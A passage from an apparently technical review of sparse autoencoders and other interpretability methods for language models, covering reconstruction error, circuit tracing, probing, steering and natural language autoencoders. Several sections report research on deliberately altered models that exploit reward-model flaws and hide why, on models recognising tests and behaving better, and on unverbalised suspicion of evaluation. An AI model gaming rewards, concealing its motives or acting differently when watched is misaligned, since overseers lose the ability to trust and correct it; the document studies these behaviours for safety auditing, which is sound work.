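0.186 + 2.708·N^(−0.317).

Halving the second term takes about nine times as many atoms. If the curve continued that far, a billion atoms would still leave 0.19 unexplained.

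They then tested whether the residual was a linear function of the activation by fitting a matrix on 150,000 activations and checking its predictions on 97,000 more. Across the SAEs they studied, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, with lower percentages for larger dictionaries. In the layer 20 SAEs, the reconstruction and the predicted residual together left about 0.122 of the activations' variance unexplained at every dictionary size. The fitted curves therefore divide the residual as follows.

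| Atoms | Total unexplained | Predictable, shrinks with size | Predictable, constant | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

A missing atom would leave a predictable residual. If the activation is (a, b) and the dictionary contains only the atom (1, 0), the residual is (0, b), which equals a fixed matrix times the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore interpret the shrinking part of the residual as features that the dictionary has not yet learned. They also found that large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

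### Why the floor does not prove nonlinear features

The constant is not a reliable measure of the share of the activation that no linear dictionary could describe, because it depends on the training settings. In the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, it is about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.16 with 512. It is also extrapolated from dictionaries of up to about a million atoms in one layer. Noise would produce a nonzero constant too, because it has no sparse description. Training failures might do the same, like those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' SAEs, which learned many wrong atoms from data that were exact sparse sums.

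Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that no matrix can predict from the activation "nonlinear error", but it doesn't prove that the features are nonlinear either. A sparsity penalty can create such error from a perfectly linear feature. In the single-atom example from the first section, inputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 gave latents of 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the residuals are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. If the residual were linear in the input, the residual for 0.6 would be 0.3, the sum of the residuals for 0.1 and 0.5.

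Conversely, a curved feature can count as linear error. If a dictionary missed the weekly circle entirely, the residual would contain the activation's projection onto the circle's plane, which a matrix can calculate exactly.

To find the source of the unpredictable part of an SAE's error, Engels and colleagues used the SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are exact sparse sums of known atoms. They passed them through the SAE again, adding noise to either the input or the output. The size of the unpredictable part correlated strongly with the output noise (0.90) but only weakly with the input noise (0.14). This suggests that most of the unpredictable error on real activations also comes from the SAE. However, a similar test with sums of random vectors did not give the expected results, so the method depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

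A better encoder doesn't remove this error. Keeping the atoms and finding the latents with an iterative solver reduced total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. If the SAE does introduce the error, slightly wrong atoms are a more likely source than poor encoding. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part of the residual left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Either curved features or noise could explain these differences.

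*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) looked more directly for interactions between latents by predicting an SAE's residual from a weighted sum of its latents and from products of pairs of them. This reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from the weighted sum and 4.5% from the products. The products should have contributed much more if the residual consisted mainly of pairwise interactions between latents the SAE had found. The experiment covered one layer of a model with three billion parameters, and it could not detect interactions with features the SAE had missed.

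Whatever its source, the residual affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part of it back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Leaving out the unpredictable part therefore hurts performance on average. This doesn't show that the model uses nonlinear features, because correcting an SAE's own mistakes would also improve the output.

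In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors hurt a model's predictions more than random errors of the same length. Claflin reproduced this result and found that SAE errors changed the model's output about three times as much as random errors did. But Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappears if the random error points along the difference between two real activations. Most random directions in a large space may have little effect on the model's output, which would make them a weak baseline.

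### When one direction dominates the variance

A single direction can account for so much of the variance that the unexplained share looks very small. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Early layers create them, and they draw attention heads towards those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most.

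SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If it has a share w of the variance, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w).

When the main direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), an SAE that leaves 0.3% of the total variance unexplained leaves 30% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. This may be why Vompa's SAEs for another Qwen model could score the same on variance explained but have such different effects on the loss.

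The floor of 0.186 for Gemma is probably less affected, because Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text. Delisle and Tan report that excluding just the first token reduces the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations also distort measurements of which latents matter. Researchers often rank latents by how much the loss rises when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Delisle and Tan trace this to groups of latents that add up to the main direction, while their perpendicular components cancel. For example, two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with weight 5, add up to (6, 0). Setting the second to zero leaves (3, 4), which introduces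 an error of 4 in a direction where the original activation was zero.

In four models, removing only the sideways components of the top latents caused 88–100% of the damage. A latent can therefore look important because of how the dictionary divides up one direction. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more can still hold for the dictionary as a whole, because importance and stability were weakly positively correlated across all latents.

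Delisle and Tan's remedy was to subtract the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The new SAEs had up to 44% less substitution loss, and their highest-ranked latents mostly reappeared across training runs with different seeds. Error outside the main direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Some of the damage attributed to linear dictionaries therefore came from the training setup, though a large residual remains. Even the standard SAEs did better outside the main direction than principal component analysis with the same number of coefficients, so the sparse model captures structure there.

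### Performance loss as lost training compute

Substitution loss is hard to judge without a scale. Many papers compare it with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

score = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

The loss recovered score compares an SAE's reconstruction with zeroing the residual stream. Zeroing destroys the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.2 with the SAE and 12.0 with zeroing, the score is 98%.

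Gao and colleagues proposed evaluating an SAE by inserting it into a model and estimating how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. In 2024 they inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. It scored 98.2% by the zeroing measure, but the resulting loss was that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures can describe the same result because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If ten times the compute lowers loss by 0.2, an SAE that raises it by 0.2 cancels the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute.

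The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq called the GPT-4 result the best he knew of at the time. He guessed that most SAEs preserved between 1% and 10% of a model's effective compute, or less, and said he would be surprised if any had reached 50% on a model of reasonable size. These estimates are now old, and the GPT-4 figure comes from a single layer and from texts of 64 tokens. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used that figure as the standard example of how much SAEs degrade a model's performance. Newer papers such as Delisle and Tan's report changes in loss, which can be converted to compute only with a suitable scaling curve for the model.

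Prediction loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict, so the 10% figure isn't the share of GPT-4's features that the SAE found. Bushnaq pointed out that an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss only slightly. The zeroing measure makes the reconstruction look better than it is. The compute scale corrects this, but it doesn't show which abilities the reconstruction has damaged.

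### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how features in one layer lead to features in another. A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP from that layer on.

Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, small errors in early layers grew as later layers processed them, and the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy tokens, which the model had predicted with over 80% confidence, but the change is still large for an error of 11.5%.

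To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the dictionary's reconstruction error back at each layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, so the substitution loss is zero by construction. The added errors, called error nodes, can still have a large influence, and two scores measure how much of the explanation does not depend on them.

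- The *completeness score* is the share of direct inputs that come from latents or prompt tokens, with more weight on the inputs to influential nodes.
- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that one can trace through latents all the way back to the prompt.

In a pair of graphs presented as representative, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37, though their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains most of the difference. In another example, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step keeps a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, the two methods should trace about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 of the influence, which is close to their replacement scores.

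So the higher replacement score comes mainly from having fewer steps, which is an improvement only if the model itself uses few steps. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it omits how the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other along the chain. Ameisen and colleagues say that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer version is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

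One test of faithfulness made the same change in the original model and in the traced version. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the match became much worse over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not fix this and made the errors in the size of the effects worse, so better reconstruction did not bring a more accurate account of the mechanism in this case.

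Error nodes can also be concentrated in the prompts that matter most. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and misspellings, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nobody could trace the refusal back to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Inputs like this are rare in training data, so they would barely affect average unexplained variance.

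A low error share doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model copied "B" from the right option, but not how it identified that option as right. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. That figure is a judgement about usefulness to a reader, not a count of prompts with a low error share.

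### A small component that changes the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the clearest evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance, in a 2026 experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment uses the Jacobian lens (a Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input). For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in a layer that, on average over a thousand prompts, most raises the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text.

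For each of many concepts, the researchers took the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted an average over other concepts. They approximated the resulting concept vector by a sum of 16 lens directions with non-negative weights. This lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

Next, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its choice (such as soccer) with the vector for another item (such as rugby). A trial succeeded if the new item started outside the model's top ten answers and rose into the top five.

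| What they exchanged | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two items | 88% |
| Lens components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders, with about 93% of the variance | 5% |

The remainder's small effect also seems to have passed through the lens directions, since the effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer.

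To get these percentages, the researchers scaled every change to the same length, although a component with 6.5% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the two components at their natural sizes, but it does show that the lens component has far more effect per unit of length. That larger effect is less surprising than it looks, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words, and the test measures which word the model says.

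The remainder has uses that this test could not detect. With the lens component suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it became worse at complex reasoning. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens can also miss a strong influence. In its example, one direction always pushes the output the same way, while another pushes just as hard but reverses its sign between contexts. Averaging cancels the second direction, so the lens identifies only the first, which can account for an arbitrarily small share of the variance. The choice of output measure also matters. In *An Exploration of the J-Lens*, a few directions seemed to dominate when effects were measured as changes to the final activation, but not when the measure was closer to the model's token scores.

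For critics of dictionaries, the experiment makes high variance explained much less reassuring. An SAE could reconstruct 93% of a concept vector and still omit the component that determines what the model reports. The 22% that a million atoms leave unexplained in Gemma could include such components.

But the same reasoning weakens the argument that a large residual must contain important computation, since 93% of a concept vector had almost no effect on this task. The influential component was a sparse weighted sum of fixed vectors, so the lens directions form a linear dictionary whose atoms are chosen for their effects instead of their variance. A dictionary trained on squared error could miss this component even though a linear dictionary can represent it. An improved lens that Anthropic described in October 2026 finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, and it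 is still one linear map per layer.

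## Whether inexact dictionaries are still useful

A model that leaves things out can still be good enough for a particular job. Smith thinks dictionaries work best as an approximation and a tool for exploring. Researchers can test this only one job at a time, and they have mostly tried three. SAEs have done badly at detecting a concept in an activation, unevenly at changing a model's behaviour, and best at discovering something that nobody had thought to look for. A bad result counts against linear dictionaries only if linearity caused it, and several of the methods that beat SAEs were linear too.

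### Detecting a known concept

Researchers train probes on labelled examples, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless. They can fit logistic regression to all the activation's dimensions, or they can train an SAE probe, which means converting the activation into SAE latents and fitting logistic regression to the few that best separate the labels.

There was good reason to expect the SAE probe to do better when labels are scarce. Logistic regression on a 2,304-dimensional activation has 2,304 weights, which fifty examples can't determine without some extra rule, such as a penalty on large weights. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights, and if one of those latents already matches the concept, a handful of examples should be enough to find it. A probe that uses latents with clear meanings should also be less affected by wrong labels and more likely to work on unfamiliar text.

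These advantages did not appear in the comparison in the first section, where logistic regression won on average in every condition. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods gave no consistent gain. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, but simpler methods then gave similar results. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but early gains repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

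In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to practical safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Linear probes again performed best. Probes on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

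These results count against SAEs but support the weak linear representation hypothesis. A linear probe can succeed only if a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the label, so harmful intent was readable along a direction. If nonlinearity had caused the SAEs' poor results, the linear probe should have done poorly too.

Part of the difference arises because logistic regression could use the labels to choose any direction, while the SAE probe, given the same labels, had to use directions fixed before the task was specified. If the concept lies along a direction with little variance, the SAE may have left it out or spread it over more latents than the probe is allowed to use. How the dictionary is trained also matters. On the texts that Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified, a dictionary trained with an iterative solver did about as well as a linear probe on the raw activations,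 so the linear form itself did not hurt performance there.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) mentions a partial exception. SAEs seemed better than the alternative for building classifiers that recognise personal information, though they were worse when the data were only in English.

### Changing what a model does

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations while it runs. With an SAE, the vector is a multiple of one atom. A common alternative is the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as one that tells the model it is being tested and a control that is otherwise the same. If concepts add in the activations, the first prompt gives *topic + style + test* and the second gives *topic + style*, so subtracting leaves only *test*. Someone has to name the concept and write the prompts, and the method relies on the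 same additivity as a dictionary.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of steering the Gemma 2 models toward a given concept. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave a score of zero. Prompting the model to include the concept did best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs were also not competitive at detecting concepts, where differences between average activations were among the best methods.

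A 2026 reply, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes this ranking. The choice of latent alone can greatly change such results. AxBench matched latents to concepts by their published descriptions, which usually summarise the texts that activate a latent. For example, a latent could be active whenever a text mentions cake, yet adding its atom might not make the model write about cake.

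In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov gave each latent one score for how well it tracked patterns in the input and another for whether it had a recognisable effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both. Discarding those with weak effects on the output made SAE steering two to three times better, which brought it close to supervised methods. This improvement came from choosing better latents, and the dictionaries remained linear. A preliminary note from Anthropic in May 2026 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

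In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues released SAEs for three Qwen3 models and used some of the latents to make the models refuse requests. They found candidates in a single example of a refusal by checking which latents were active most often and most strongly on the refusing words. The steering shows that the latents affect the models' output, but the test is lenient. It counts any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the aim was to make the models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a method that only made them apologetic would score well.

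When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. Google DeepMind's researchers found this disappointing, because in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would help to steer against such an abstract concept.

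The method that outperformed the SAE in that case started with a description of the concept. It also added a single direction to an activation, so the SAE didn't do worse because the concept was nonlinear. Prompting's better performance in AxBench is even weaker evidence about linearity, since prompting doesn't decompose activations and developers train language models to follow instructions.

### Discovering what nobody had named

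Researchers have to choose a concept before they can build a probe or steering vector for it. An SAE learns its latents from unlabelled activations, and researchers can then look through those latents for something unexpected.

In one search of this kind, researchers found latents that track whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing in a prompt. Changing these latents affected whether the model attempted an answer or said that it didn't know. Google DeepMind finds the result interesting because the search did not involve refusals to answer. There are many ways to find a vector that makes a model say "I don't know", so finding one on purpose would prove little. The effect is more surprising in a vector chosen for another reason.

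Researchers also used a cross-layer transcoder to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that it already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it began the second line. Because the method was a transcoder, this evidence supports sparse dictionaries in general, not SAEs specifically. Engels and colleagues did use an SAE, and by grouping its atoms they found the circles that critics now cite against SAEs.

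The evidence from finding hidden goals is weaker. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and asked others to find out what was wrong with the model. SAEs helped, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well, and a few of the documents were obviously suspicious. In a later version, investigating agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model and failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked those documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) therefore raises the possibility that the first SAE worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

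Inexactness does less harm in discovery because one useful latent can be enough. If only 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents are useful, researchers waste time on the other 9,900, but they can confirm the useful ones by experiment. The same dictionary is much less useful for showing that something is absent. If no latent for deception is active, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the dictionary may have missed the relevant feature.

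Google DeepMind reaches a similar view from experience, that SAEs are powerful for discovery without labels but that anyone who knows what they want to study does better to build a dataset for it. This also explains much of the difference between tasks, because detection and steering tests usually use concepts chosen in advance, which favors supervised methods.

### A control with nearly random atoms

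A lead is useful only if the latent's description is reliable. Researchers usually check this with automated interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a description, and a test then measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active on other texts.

Korznikov and colleagues applied this check to the partly random SAEs described in the first section. In one version, they kept the atoms close to their random starting directions while the rest of the SAE learned. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 on classifying texts from a small number of latents, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

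Random atoms probably score this well because the interpretability score doesn't use the atom. The score depends on which texts activate the latent, which the encoder determines. If the encoder learns to activate a latent on French text, "French text" describes the latent very well, even if its atom points in an arbitrary direction and adding that atom wouldn't make the model write French. Chance matches between random atoms and real features don't explain the scores, because even the best of 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

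Atoms near their random starting directions aren't entirely random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that direction. A similarity of 0.6 could be enough to edit a fact, the test on which trained SAEs had no advantage.

Trained atoms did beat random ones on the more demanding circuit test that Shi and colleagues cite. So training improves the atoms, but the common scores barely reflect this. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a feature. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that automatic explanations can score well even for a model with random weights.

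The control can't show whether linear dictionaries are adequate, because it compares two kinds of SAE that are both linear dictionaries, one with learned atoms and one with nearly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data suggest that nonlinearity isn't the cause of poor recovery, since the features in those data were simply added together.

### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the list of atoms with a few paragraphs of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they did so because the outputs of SAEs and similar tools "don't speak for themselves" and still need someone to interpret them.

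A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, placed in a prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description. It runs this text through its layers up to the one that the activation came from, then converts the result at the last token into a vector. Training minimises

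‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R is the reconstructor.

The reconstructor can learn from this error by regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because words are discrete and the error doesn't change smoothly with them. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to lower errors more likely. For example, if three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the second becomes more likely and the first becomes less likely.

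Plain copies of a model don't work as a starting point, because the verbaliser hasn't been trained on activations in place of words and outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on activations paired with another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text. At that stage the NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

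An NLA's reconstruction is not a sum over parts of its description, because the effect of deleting a sentence depends on the sentences around it. In an SAE, removing latent i changes the reconstruction by exactly zᵢaᵢ, whatever else is active. This difference could help with the binding problem, since a language model can turn "a blue triangle and a red square" and "a red triangle and a blue square" into different vectors even though they contain the same words.

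The clearest comparison with SAEs comes from an audit of a deliberately altered Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An investigating agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting recognised flaws in reward models.

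Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE for this model on general text. Agents with the NLA could find the cause without access to the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition tested. It had latents for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, and it gave no benefit when agents could search only the first-stage documents, because a plain search worked well.

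The NLA and the SAE differed in more than whether they were linear. The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE started without that knowledge and saw only general text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the altered model knew. Testing a verbaliser copied from the unaltered model would help separate the advantage of this knowledge from that of being able to express relations in words.

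The result does add to the evidence that variance explained is a poor guide to usefulness. An NLA that explains 60–80% of the variance explains less than many SAEs do, although the models and layers differ. Among NLAs, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller models but did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions reveal.

### How far to trust the descriptions

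NLAs often make false statements about the text the model has read. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes are more accurate than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The rate of false claims barely changed during training, even as reconstruction improved.

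*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answered this by deleting single claims and measuring the reconstruction error. Removing true claims increased the error more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any one claim. An SAE has an advantage here because each latent's contribution to the reconstruction is known exactly, even if the latent's meaning is uncertain.

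Paraphrasing an NLA's descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. There was therefore less reason than expected to worry that the NLA's two parts had developed a private code, with information hidden in the verbaliser's choice of words.

Claims about a model's unspoken thoughts are harder to check because nobody can observe those thoughts directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, reading 50 random tokens from each response. They found them in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the suspicion in writing. For ordinary coding sessions, the figure was 4%. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected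 suspicion less often than the model wrote it down. The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

Linear dictionaries can help test hypotheses suggested by nonlinear methods. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions from the NLA, a nonlinear method, suggested that the model had already calculated the answer and was relying on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how features from an SAE (a linear dictionary) affect the output, supported this. It contained a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was already active on the original problem and outweighed the one for 92.

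Researchers also use directions when they change a model with NLAs. To alter the rhyme about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. This worked about half the time when the added vector was strong enough. The method relies on additivity, as does steering with a pair of prompts.

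### Why laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Most of the reasons the two teams give concern their priorities rather than the adequacy of linear dictionaries, though critics could take the change as evidence against the dictionaries.

Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that their team would put less effort into basic SAE research, partly because of the results on harmful intent. By December, the team had adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes this as choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks that researchers can test on current models. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It also found that many existing techniques struggle with models that reason at length or act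 as agents.

Google DeepMind also regrets how it studied SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing what a smaller error would make possible. It gave SAE research lower priority because the benefits did not seem to justify the field's investment, though it did not think SAEs were useless. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still welcomes SAE research aimed at tasks such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

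One of its reasons does concern dictionaries directly, namely that their approximation error is significant and shows no sign of disappearing. As evidence, it notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. But we would expect the same result if the missing parts were linear features that the smaller SAEs had no room for. It also lists self-repair as an obstacle, in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers remove something, but this would complicate experiments on nonlinear components just as much.

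Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. It had aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems. Both would be reasons to change priorities even if dictionaries worked perfectly.

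Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Some of Anthropic's monitors are now based on such translations, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey's comments are better evidence that dictionaries fell short of the original goal, but they don't show that linearity was the reason, since a complete account would also have to explain attention and the interactions between thousands of parts. Work on SAEs has also continued, and in a June 2026 note Anthropic described a new type that averages activations over a whole turn of conversation.

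*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability methods by tasks makes them compete with simpler methods that don't use the model's internals, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. Google DeepMind answers that a task such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone can test understanding. An SAE could do well on such a test without reconstructing every activation, as long as it found the few factors responsible for the behaviour.

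## What linear sparse coding explained about visual cortex

Linear dictionaries had their first major success in vision science. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained one on photographs, and most of its atoms came to resemble the receptive fields of V1 neurons, the patterns of light that drive those neurons. The atoms had not been designed to look like this, so the result seemed to explain why V1 neurons respond as they do. How much it explains depends on how close the match is and what else could have produced it.

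### Efficient coding

The experiment grew out of an idea that Attneave proposed in 1954 and Barlow in 1961, that nervous systems should "exploit the statistical dependencies contained in sensory signals" (Olshausen, *Things we think we know, and things we should know*). Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each black or white equally often, and they match 90% of the time. Reporting them separately takes 2 bits. Reporting the first pixel and then whether the second differs takes only 1.47 bits on average, because the second differs only 10% of the time. The receiver can still recover both pixels, but the two reports are now statistically independent and the second is usually zero.

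Principal component analysis removes the simplest dependencies, correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field point out that this isn't enough for natural images, because the analysis gives identical-looking components for photographs and for noise that matches the photographs' strength at each spatial frequency but has no edges. An oriented line involves at least three points, so pairwise statistics miss it. Theyَ demonstrated this by generating new images from a picture of squiggly lines. The lines disappeared when the new images had similar statistics to the original only for pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart. When they matched the statistics of three-by-three-pixel blocks instead, the new images had oriented structure like the original's.

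### Olshausen and Field's experiments

Before training, Olshausen and Field filtered their photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest to boost fine detail relative to broad patches of light and dark. Because broad patches hold most of the variance in a natural scene, they would otherwise have dominated the squared error. The retina seems to do something similar, since its output cells also even out the strengths of different frequencies, according to Braun's *Sparse Coding* (2020).

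The atoms started as random patterns but developed three properties of simple cells, the V1 neurons whose responses are closest to linear. Most were localised, covering a small part of the patch. They were also oriented, like a short bar or edge at a particular angle, and band-pass, containing detail within a limited range of sizes.

In a control experiment, Olshausen and Field ran the method on artificial images. When they built the images from a few randomly chosen single pixels, the atoms became single pixels. The method also recovered gratings (repeating stripes that fill the whole patch) and localised, striped patterns that overlapped one another. The edge-like atoms therefore reflect something about photographs and were not imposed by the method.

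Training also made the code sparser. The entropy of the latents, which measures how many bits it takes to encode each one, fell from 4.6 to 4.0. Their kurtosis, which is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large, rose from 7 to 20. But the latents had positive kurtosis even with random atoms, because the penalty pushes latents towards zero whatever the atoms are. So sparse activity alone is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the structure of its data.

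### Why the responses are nonlinear

Competition between atoms makes the responses of an overcomplete model nonlinear even when the sparsity penalty is tiny. If a dictionary has exactly as many independent atoms as the input has dimensions, only one set of latents reproduces a given input exactly, and it is a linear function of that input. With an overcomplete dictionary, many sets of latents reproduce the input exactly, and the sparsity penalty determines which one the model uses.

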